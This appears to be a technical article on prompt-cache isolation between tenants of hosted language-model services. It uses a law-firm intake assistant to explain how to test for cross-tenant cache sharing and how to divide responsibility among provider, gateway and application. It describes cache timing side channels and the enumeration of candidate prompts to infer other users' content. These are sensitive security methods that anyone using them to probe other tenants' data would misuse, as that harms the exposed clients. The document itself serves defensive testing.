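Customers can avoid OpenRouter's shared credentials by registering their own provider key ("bring your own key", or BYOK). However, according to OpenRouter's *BYOK*, requests fall back to OpenRouter's shared endpoints by default if the customer's keys fail or reach a rate limit. A customer could therefore pass an isolation test when traffic is light and lose the isolation when traffic exceeds the limit, even though the requests would still succeed.

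The "Always use for this provider" setting prevents the fallback, though customers may then see rate-limit errors. A filter can also restrict a key to certain models, and requests for other models skip that key and may use shared capacity. Developers can open a request's raw metadata on OpenRouter's activity page to see every provider attempt and its status code.

For the intake assistant, one provider key would separate the developer from OpenRouter's other customers but not the 40 law firms from one another. The developer could register a provider key for each firm and use another of OpenRouter's filters to limit that key to requests made with the firm's OpenRouter key. This works only if the provider keeps a separate cache for each key, as Anthropic's own API does for keys from different workspaces. OpenAI doesn't promise this separation for keys from the same organization.

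### Why a miss needs a positive control

In nine of Fahey's 18 combinations, the same account or provider key played both roles, so the tester should have found a cache. Fahey found one in all nine by combining the two signals. Timing alone found only four, and it did not detect OpenAI's cache on any route. A timing test that finds nothing between two OpenAI accounts is therefore weak evidence of isolation, because it would probably have found nothing even if they shared a cache.

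The token counts are much better evidence than timing for OpenAI, which on the direct route reported cached tokens within one account and none between two accounts. For Fireworks, which usually reported no counts, timing is the better evidence because it detected the cache in all three tests where one should have been available.

The test may not detect a difference in average response time. In the direct same-account tests, hits were 41 milliseconds faster than misses at OpenAI and 42 milliseconds faster at Fireworks. Only Fireworks passed the threshold, presumably because its response times varied less.

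In Groq's direct same-account test, hits were unexpectedly slower than misses, averaging 0.766 seconds against 0.460. This still counted as a detection because Fahey's p-values match the two-sided version of the test, which detects a difference in either direction. A few very slow requests may have raised the average, or something unrelated to the cache may have delayed the hits. The timing result alone would not confirm that Groq was caching, but its token count does.

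Fahey's text also gives the wrong range of p-values for the direct tests between accounts. The range given is 0.13 to 0.69, but the table lists 0.0083 for Groq, and the 0.13 comes from OpenAI's same-account test. In the Groq test, the second account's probes were on average 140 milliseconds faster than new prompts. Groq reported no cached tokens, so cache sharing is unlikely. But a developer who got this result between two law firms should repeat the test before reporting that it found no sign of sharing.

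OpenAI's hit rate through OpenRouter was 4.8%, or 12 hits in 250 requests. This is far below the majority that Fahey's own rule requires, but Fahey rightly reports it as a leak anyway. A random prompt can't match thousands of tokens by chance, so even one confirmed hit shows that the accounts shared a cache at that moment. The majority rule is useful for judging how reliably a cache works, but not for judging whether accounts are kept apart. To find a leak this rare by timing at a threshold of 10⁻⁸, a tester would need about 8,300 pairs, even if every hit were instantaneous.

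A missing count of cached tokens can also be ambiguous, since it may mean that nothing was cached or that the provider didn't report it. Fahey writes that Fireworks does not report cached tokens, but the table marks Fireworks as reporting them when both roles used the same customer key.

Load can also make a timing test miss a working cache. When Abu Bakar added traffic to the vLLM server, the timing signal nearly disappeared, but the engine's counters still recorded cache hits.

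In all these cases, a miss between two users is evidence of isolation only if the same test, using the same signal, detects a hit where one should exist. That expected hit is the positive control. The new random prompt is the negative control, which shows that the test doesn't always report a hit.

Sun and colleagues include both controls in a test of four requests. The first user sends a prompt, the second user sends the same prompt, the first user repeats it, and the second user sends an unrelated one. If h is the number of cached tokens in a hit, the four cached-token counts can be read as follows.

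| Cached tokens reported | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0, h, h, 0 | The second user read the first user's entry |
| 0, 0, h, 0 | Caching worked, and the second user missed the entry in this trial |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Caching did not work, so the trial shows nothing |
| 0, h, h, h | Even the new prompt hit, so the trial is invalid |

The second pattern can also appear when the service takes a moment to make a cache entry available, because the second user may miss the entry just before the first user's repeat hits it. The tester can avoid this by having the first user repeat the prompt both before and after the second user's turn.

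### Testing two firms on the intake assistant

Suppose the developer has given each law firm a partition key and wants to check that it works. The developer creates accounts for two colleagues at one test firm and one user at an opposing test firm. All three should use the assistant's normal login and interface, because a script that calls the provider directly would skip the code that computes and attaches the key.

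1. In a test environment, temporarily give both firms the same partition key.
2. Have the first colleague upload a random 12,000-token document as the first message of a new session, and repeat it in further sessions until the server records a hit.
3. Have the second colleague and the opposing user each upload the same document in a new session. Have the opposing user also upload a new random document as the baseline.
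4. Record the time to first token and the cached-token count on the application server.
5. Repeat with new documents, varying the order of the uploads in step 3.
6. Restore the firms' separate keys and run the whole test again.

In the first run, the opposing user should hit the cache, which proves that the test can detect this leak. In the second run, the opposing user should miss while the second colleague still hits. Only the key changes between runs, so the developer can attribute the difference to it.

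The baseline count may not be zero. If the firm's 4,000-token system prompt is already in the cache, a request with a new document will still show about 4,000 cached tokens. A hit on the uploaded document would raise the count to about 16,000.

The users upload identical documents because some services don't reuse part of a message. CacheProbe's prompts share 95% of one message, so on OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards they would miss the cache even within a single account, unless the tester placed an explicit breakpoint after the shared part in both requests. If a tester ran CacheProbe's test unchanged on these models, every account would look isolated, and only the positive control would reveal the mistake.

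The number of rounds determines how rare a leak the test can find. If a fraction r of probes hit, the chance of seeing no hit in n rounds is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

At the 4.8% rate that Fahey found for OpenAI through OpenRouter, a 20-round test would miss the leak 37% of the time. The developer would need 61 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit. Both figures assume the rounds are independent, but requests sent close together may keep reaching the same machines, so it's better to spread the rounds over several days. On OpenAI, the developer should also stay below 15 requests per minute to avoid overflow to other machines.

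### When the key separates only the reported counts

If the developer uses OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` on GPT-5.6 or later, the token count can't show whether the two users are kept apart, because accounting separation should keep the opposing user's count at the baseline even if the machine reuses the first firm's tensors. Response time is the only remaining signal and needs its own positive control. A reported hit for the second colleague isn't enough, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee that a request with a reported hit runs faster.

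Long documents make this test practical, because a hit on 12,000 tokens saves more than five seconds at the speed Song and colleagues estimated. If every upload by the second colleague is faster than every baseline, 15 rounds are enough to pass the threshold of 10⁻⁸ in a one-sided test, because the chance of such a split among 30 times drawn from the same distribution is 1 in 155,117,520. A hit would save less time on faster hardware, so the developer may then need longer documents or more rounds.

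| Opposing user's count | Response times | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Above the baseline | Any | The firms share entries, perhaps because the key is missing |
| At the baseline | The opposing user is as fast as the second colleague | The key hides the count but not the reuse |
| At the baseline | The opposing user is as slow as the baseline, and the second colleague is faster | The test found no sharing |
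| At the baseline | The second colleague is no faster than the baseline | The timing test doesn't work, so it shows nothing |

Even the third result doesn't prove that the key partitions the cache. The opposing user's requests may have gone to a different machine, or OpenAI may delay answers to hide cache hits. The developer can accurately tell the firms that the test found no timing difference between them under these conditions, but not that OpenAI stores their tensors separately.

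A developer who runs vLLM can usually avoid timing. The engine counts the tokens it looks up in the cache and the tokens it finds there, and Abu Bakar used these counters to confirm that caching worked. On a test server with no other traffic, the developer can read the counters before and after the opposing user's upload. If the number of tokens found rises by about 12,000 more than it does for a new document, the firms share a cache.

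The developer should run the test separately for chat, uploads and background jobs, since each may attach the key in different code. The developer should also repeat it after any change of model, provider or gateway, and after any edit that moves text near the start of the prompt. If the provider's token counts are reliable for this purpose, a short version can run automatically before every release. It should stop the release if the opposing user gets a hit or if the second colleague doesn't get one.

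## Dividing responsibility between provider, gateway and application

If a test shows that Norvale's lawyers can hit another firm's cache entries, the developer has to work out who can fix it. Keeping two end users apart requires being able to identify who sent each request, prevent one person's requests from using data left behind by another's, and check that this separation works. An application with its own database can do all three, but once it calls a hosted model, these abilities are split between different companies.

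| Shared state | Who knows the end user | Who can enforce separation | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | The application | The provider | The provider, by inspecting the cache; the application, less reliably, by testing with two users |
| Batch | The application | The provider | The provider |
| Stored context, in the application's database | The application | The application | The application |
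| Stored context, on the provider's servers | The application | The application, by checking the owner before each call; the provider, if it accepts an end-user identifier | The application |
| Gateway traffic | The application; the gateway knows only its own customer | The provider controls the cache, and the gateway controls which credential and fields reach it | The gateway, from its configuration; its customers, by testing with two accounts |

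The application has the least control in the batch row. It can identify two requests as coming from opposing firms, but it cannot keep them out of the same step or check whether they shared one. A developer who runs vLLM on their own servers has all three abilities in every row except the gateway's, though one team may run the engine while another writes the application.

New features can add to the application's responsibilities. OpenAI's cache diagnostics, for example, can compare a request with any recent response from the same organization, so the application's server has to choose the response. If the browser could supply the response's identifier, one of Norvale's lawyers might compare a guess with another firm's interview.

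The application developer is also best placed to notice an attack in progress. NVIDIA advises developers to monitor for enumeration, in which someone tries many candidates one after another. The provider sees the assistant's 1,000 users as one busy customer, but the developer can see that a single login has sent 4,000 nearly identical messages. Monitoring would catch an attempt to reconstruct a message, but probably not six conflict checks with six names, because such checks are routine at a law firm.

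### The case for isolating end users by default

Fahey traces the leaks at OpenRouter to the providers' assumption that all users of an organization's credentials trust one another. When a gateway's customers all use its credentials, sharing between them looks intentional to the provider. The gateway's operator sees its role as only forwarding requests and may not know how the provider caches them. Fahey calls this a "shared responsibility gap", and both companies may miss it unless someone tests for it. The same gap can arise with a company's internal proxy or API management platform. The intake assistant also serves rivals through one credential, though it isn't a gateway.

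One response is that providers should isolate end users without being asked. This argument needs three premises:

1. People behind one credential may not trust each other.
2. Only the provider can control which requests reuse stored tensors.
3. The provider can tell those people apart.

The first premise is true of the intake assistant and of a public gateway. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu and colleagues) calls the risk of sharing within an organization slight, because the organization's owner fully controls who is a member. Its example is a company whose chief executive knows things that other staff should not. The developer of the intake assistant also controls who gets a login, but can't remove Norvale's lawyers for opposing another customer, because both firms are supposed to have access.

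The second premise holds for hosted services. On a self-hosted engine, the developer has that control.

The third premise fails because all the requests arrive with the same key. A provider could still isolate requests by default, without knowing anyone's identity, if it allowed no cache reuse until the customer declared which requests may share. Sun and Xiao's design does this by starting every request in its own group. This default would protect a gateway's customers even if the gateway did nothing, but developers who declared no groups would lose the savings from caching.

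Providers give other reasons for leaving separation optional. Fireworks separates accounts on its serverless service "to prevent data leakage and timing attacks", but leaves separation optional inside a dedicated deployment, where it considers the timing risk minor. The attack is the same in both places, so the difference seems to depend on who Fireworks expects to be sharing each one. OpenAI presents separate keys as an option for applications that need them and tells other developers to omit the key.

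*Prompt Cache as Covert Channel* (2026), a personal blog post on tianpan.co, points out that many enterprises are a single trust boundary, and these defaults suit them. Whether shared caching is the right default therefore depends partly on how many accounts serve outside customers, which providers don't appear to publish. It also depends on who is harmed when the default is wrong. A developer who gets isolation unnecessarily sees a higher bill and can correct the mistake, whereas one who needs isolation but gets sharing may notice nothing unusual while their customers are exposed.

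### The case for leaving it to the application

tianpan.co concludes that the provider's boundary doesn't separate a software company's customers when they share one provider account: "You have to build that yourself." This is accurate advice for a developer today. As a principle for dividing responsibility, it assumes that whoever knows the end users should keep them apart, but knowing them doesn't give the application control over the cache.

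A self-hosted engine comes closest to supporting the principle. The tianpan.co post *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026) describes vLLM's cache salt as "opt-in and application-enforced". The salt is optional, but the application only supplies it, and the engine enforces the separation. If the engine ignored the salt, the application's only recourse would be to change the prompt.

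Developers on services without a clear partition key already have to build separation into their prompts, and that separation fails if someone moves an identifier or a cache breakpoint. The application has no workaround for batches.

A gateway weakens the principle further, because it can change a request after it leaves the application. According to Anthropic, a gateway may forward Claude Code's cache markers, reject the request, or remove the markers and still return a successful answer. Removing the markers makes the conversation more expensive, so someone will eventually notice. If a gateway removed a partition key in the same way, the bill would be smaller, and the application would keep running as if its users were separate.

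### A partition from the provider and an identity from the application

Responsibility for the prompt cache is better divided according to what each party can do. The provider offers and enforces a partition, and the application sends a trustworthy identity with every request.

Microsoft's advice on retrieval supports this division. Microsoft says that if a service directly accesses the documents an application adds to its prompts, the service must support the tenant separation the application needs. Microsoft makes this point about documents, but the reasoning also fits a prompt cache, because the engine reads the cache directly and the application never accesses it.

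The intake assistant sends an HMAC value with which the provider can see which requests belong together without learning who anyone is.

| What the division requires | Intake assistant on a hosted service | Application behind a gateway | Self-hosted vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trustworthy identity | The application takes it from the login | The application identifies the firm, and the gateway identifies the application | The application takes it from the login |
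| An enforced partition | Fireworks and DeepSeek document a partition key, and Anthropic separates workspaces on its own API; OpenAI's documentation is unclear | The provider must offer one, and the gateway must pass it on | The engine includes the salt in its hashes |
| Protection against a missing identity | The application must refuse to send the request | Both the application and the gateway must refuse | The application must refuse, because requests without a salt share one pool |

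The gateway column should include more than Fahey's proposed remedy. Fahey recommends that OpenRouter send a different identifier for each of its users and that providers partition their caches by that identifier. This would separate the intake assistant's cache entries from those of OpenRouter's other customers. But OpenRouter's user is the developer, so all 40 law firms would have the same identifier.

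Passing on only the application's own key has the opposite problem. Two unrelated applications could both use "firm-17" and end up in one partition. The gateway should therefore combine what it knows with what the application tells it:

key = HMAC(K, customer identifier + ":" + application's key)

K is the gateway's secret, and the customer identifier comes from the gateway's own login check. The identifier must not contain a colon, or two different pairs could produce the same string. With this formula, an application that sends the wrong key can mix up its own users but can't reach another customer's entries.

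The weak point is the last row of the table. One background program that omits the key can undo the separation, and the provider can't tell an accidental omission from a deliberate choice to share. Providers could close this gap with an account setting that rejects any request without a key. Similar settings exist for other purposes. Microsoft Foundry's hosted agents have a mode that rejects session requests without an isolation key. When a customer asks Google Cloud to disable prompt caching for Claude in a project, Google rejects any request from that project that tries to use caching. In both cases, a mistake causes an error that the developer will see.

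The same split makes less sense for other kinds of state. Batches have to be the provider's responsibility alone, because an identifier from the application would help only if the scheduler used it. The application is solely responsible for its own database.

### What Microsoft's guidance assigns to each party

Cloud companies publish shared-responsibility statements that split security tasks between themselves and their customers. Microsoft's statement for AI divides a system into the platform that runs the model, the application that calls it, and the way people use it. Security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks", although the provider may offer some controls as settings.

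By that rule, Microsoft should enforce a cache partition and the developer should configure it, although the statement mentions neither prompt caches nor end users who share one customer's account. Its advice on the platform layer is about filtering harmful inputs and outputs. In separate guidance on services such as Azure AI, Microsoft takes responsibility for operating and securing the platform and makes the customer, here the developer, responsible for identity and access. That guidance doesn't establish that Microsoft must offer a partition for each of the developer's customers.

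Guidance on organizing an AI platform can lead developers to put different customers in the same project. Microsoft recommends one Foundry project for each use case, and AWS recommends one Bedrock project for each application. The intake assistant is one application with one use, so a developer who follows either recommendation puts all 40 firms in one project. Microsoft also recommends that every shared platform have a named owner who handles quotas, access reviews and incidents. A developer running their own engine should make that person responsible for the salt too, since the application team may assume that the engine team has dealt with it.

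Microsoft's guide to multitenant applications on Azure OpenAI is much more specific about the developer's duties. Azure doesn't control which tenant may use which model deployment, so the application has to. The application should store response identifiers under the tenant they belong to, and check the tenant again when it collects the result of a background task. If it combines several tenants' requests in one batch job, it has to return each answer to the right tenant. Separate jobs for each tenant are easier to manage, because Azure can cancel a whole job but not one request within it.

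The guide also warns against relying on the language model to pass on a tenant's identity. The application's own code should add the identity whenever it calls another system. The application can't reliably do this for tools that run on the provider's side, such as the code interpreter, so Microsoft recommends separate containers or configurations for each tenant.

The guide rates four arrangements for data isolation but doesn't mention prompt caches. Microsoft promises not to share those caches between subscriptions, and the table compares the guide's ratings with that boundary. An instance here is an Azure OpenAI resource, which can hold several model deployments.

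| Arrangement for the 40 firms | Data isolation, as rated by Microsoft | Subscriptions | Does the cache promise separate the firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance and one deployment for everyone | Low | The developer's | No |
| One instance, with a deployment for each firm | Medium | The developer's | No |
| An instance for each firm | High | The developer's | No |
| Each firm's own instance | High | Each firm's | Yes, at least for in-memory retention |

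A developer could move every firm to its own instance, truthfully report the high rating and still have no promise that the firms' caches are separate. The caches may be separate in practice, so the developer should ask Microsoft or run the two-firm test before paying for 40 instances.

In the last arrangement, each firm becomes Microsoft's customer, grants the intake assistant access and manages its own instance. A large firm with its own technical staff might prefer this, but a practice with three lawyers probably wouldn't. The developer also has to handle access to all those subscriptions. Microsoft suggests registering the assistant once as an application that each firm can authorize. If every firm handed over credentials instead, the developer would have to store 40 sets of them.

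### Professional rules, contracts and security standards

The law firms that use the intake assistant have their own reasons to ask about isolation. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, uses a multitenant Azure OpenAI system as an example in its AI guidance. It advises lawyers to examine how such a provider isolates data and to require explicit safeguards in the agreement. The firms would need to ask the assistant's developer, which can answer for the application's database but needs the model provider's help to answer for the cache.

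A promise that "each tenant's data is isolated" is ambiguous. The developer might take "tenant" to mean a law firm and "data" to mean stored interviews, while the provider means developer accounts and cached tensors. Definitions of data can also leave things out. For Claude's prompt caching, Google Cloud says that its additional protections for customer data don't apply to hashes, which it uses only for caching. A contract should say whether its promises cover hashes and cached tensors as well as text.

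Under European data-protection law, a controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The law firms would probably be controllers, with the developer as their processor and the model provider as a further processor, but a lawyer should confirm these roles for each contract. Client details pass through both the developer and the provider, though each firm may have an agreement with only one of them. Before signing, the developer should compare its promises to the firms, line by line, with the provider's promises to it. If the provider's data-processing agreement covers only separation between accounts, the developer can't rely on it to support a promise to separate firms within one account.

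Security standards can help make a broad promise testable. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements, each assigned to one of three levels. Level 2 covers systems that face customers or process personal data, so it applies to the intake assistant. Level 3 adds advanced controls for regulated industries and likely targets of sophisticated attacks.

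OWASP suggests citing specific requirements when evaluating vendors. None of its 12 chapter titles mentions prompt caching or batching, so a developer should look under infrastructure, access control, and memory and embeddings. A typical requirement is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The developer and provider could write a requirement for the cache in the same form, which an auditor could test: "Verify that a request from one law firm never reuses a cache entry created by another." If the contract cites OWASP's requirements, it should include the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbering may change.

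### What each party should put in writing

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues argue that API users need to know a provider's caching policy. A single company-wide policy statement may not be enough, because their autumn 2024 audit found cache sharing between organizations on an OpenAI embedding model but not on GPT-4o mini.

A provider should state:

- the boundary for each kind of state, and any differences between models, hosting options and retention settings;
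- what each identifier field enforces between requests with *different* values, including whether it separates the stored tensors, the reported token counts and the response times;
- whether a request with a missing identifier fails or joins a shared pool, and which pool;
- the shortest and longest time an entry can last, since a setting such as OpenAI's 12-hour lifetime guarantees a minimum and doesn't set a deadline for deletion;
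- whether different end users' requests can run in the same batch, and whether one can affect the content of another's answer;
- how a customer can test the cache boundary, and whether a reported miss means that the machine reused nothing;
- how much notice customers will get before a boundary changes.

A gateway's operator needs to document whose credential the gateway uses on each route and when it falls back to another. The operator should also list every caching field that the gateway forwards, renames or removes, and state whether it separates its own customers before a request reaches the provider. The gateway should show customers which provider served each request, because they can't otherwise tell whose cache boundary applied.

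The application owes its customers answers about their own firm. Suppose the developer runs the intake assistant on a dedicated Fireworks deployment, sends a different isolation key for each firm and has completed the two-firm test. The developer could then give the firms these answers:

| A law firm's question | The developer's answer | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reuse computation from our prompts? | Only people at your firm. Your own lawyers share a cache. | Fireworks' description of its isolation key, and the developer's test |
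| Can another firm's request run in the same batch as ours? | Yes, we assume so. | The normal behavior of inference engines; Fireworks should confirm it |
| Who can open our stored interviews? | Your firm's users. Our server checks the firm on every read and write. | The developer's code and tests |
| Does a gateway handle our requests? | No. | The developer's configuration |
| When did you last test the cache? | December 1, 2026. We ran 61 rounds with two test firms and found no sharing. The same test detected sharing when we gave both firms one key. | The developer's dated test record |

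If OpenAI were the provider, the first answer would have to be weaker: "We send a separate cache key for each firm, and our test found no difference in response times. OpenAI doesn't say whether it stores the firms' tensors separately." With this answer, a firm can decide whether to upload a document that its opponent also holds.
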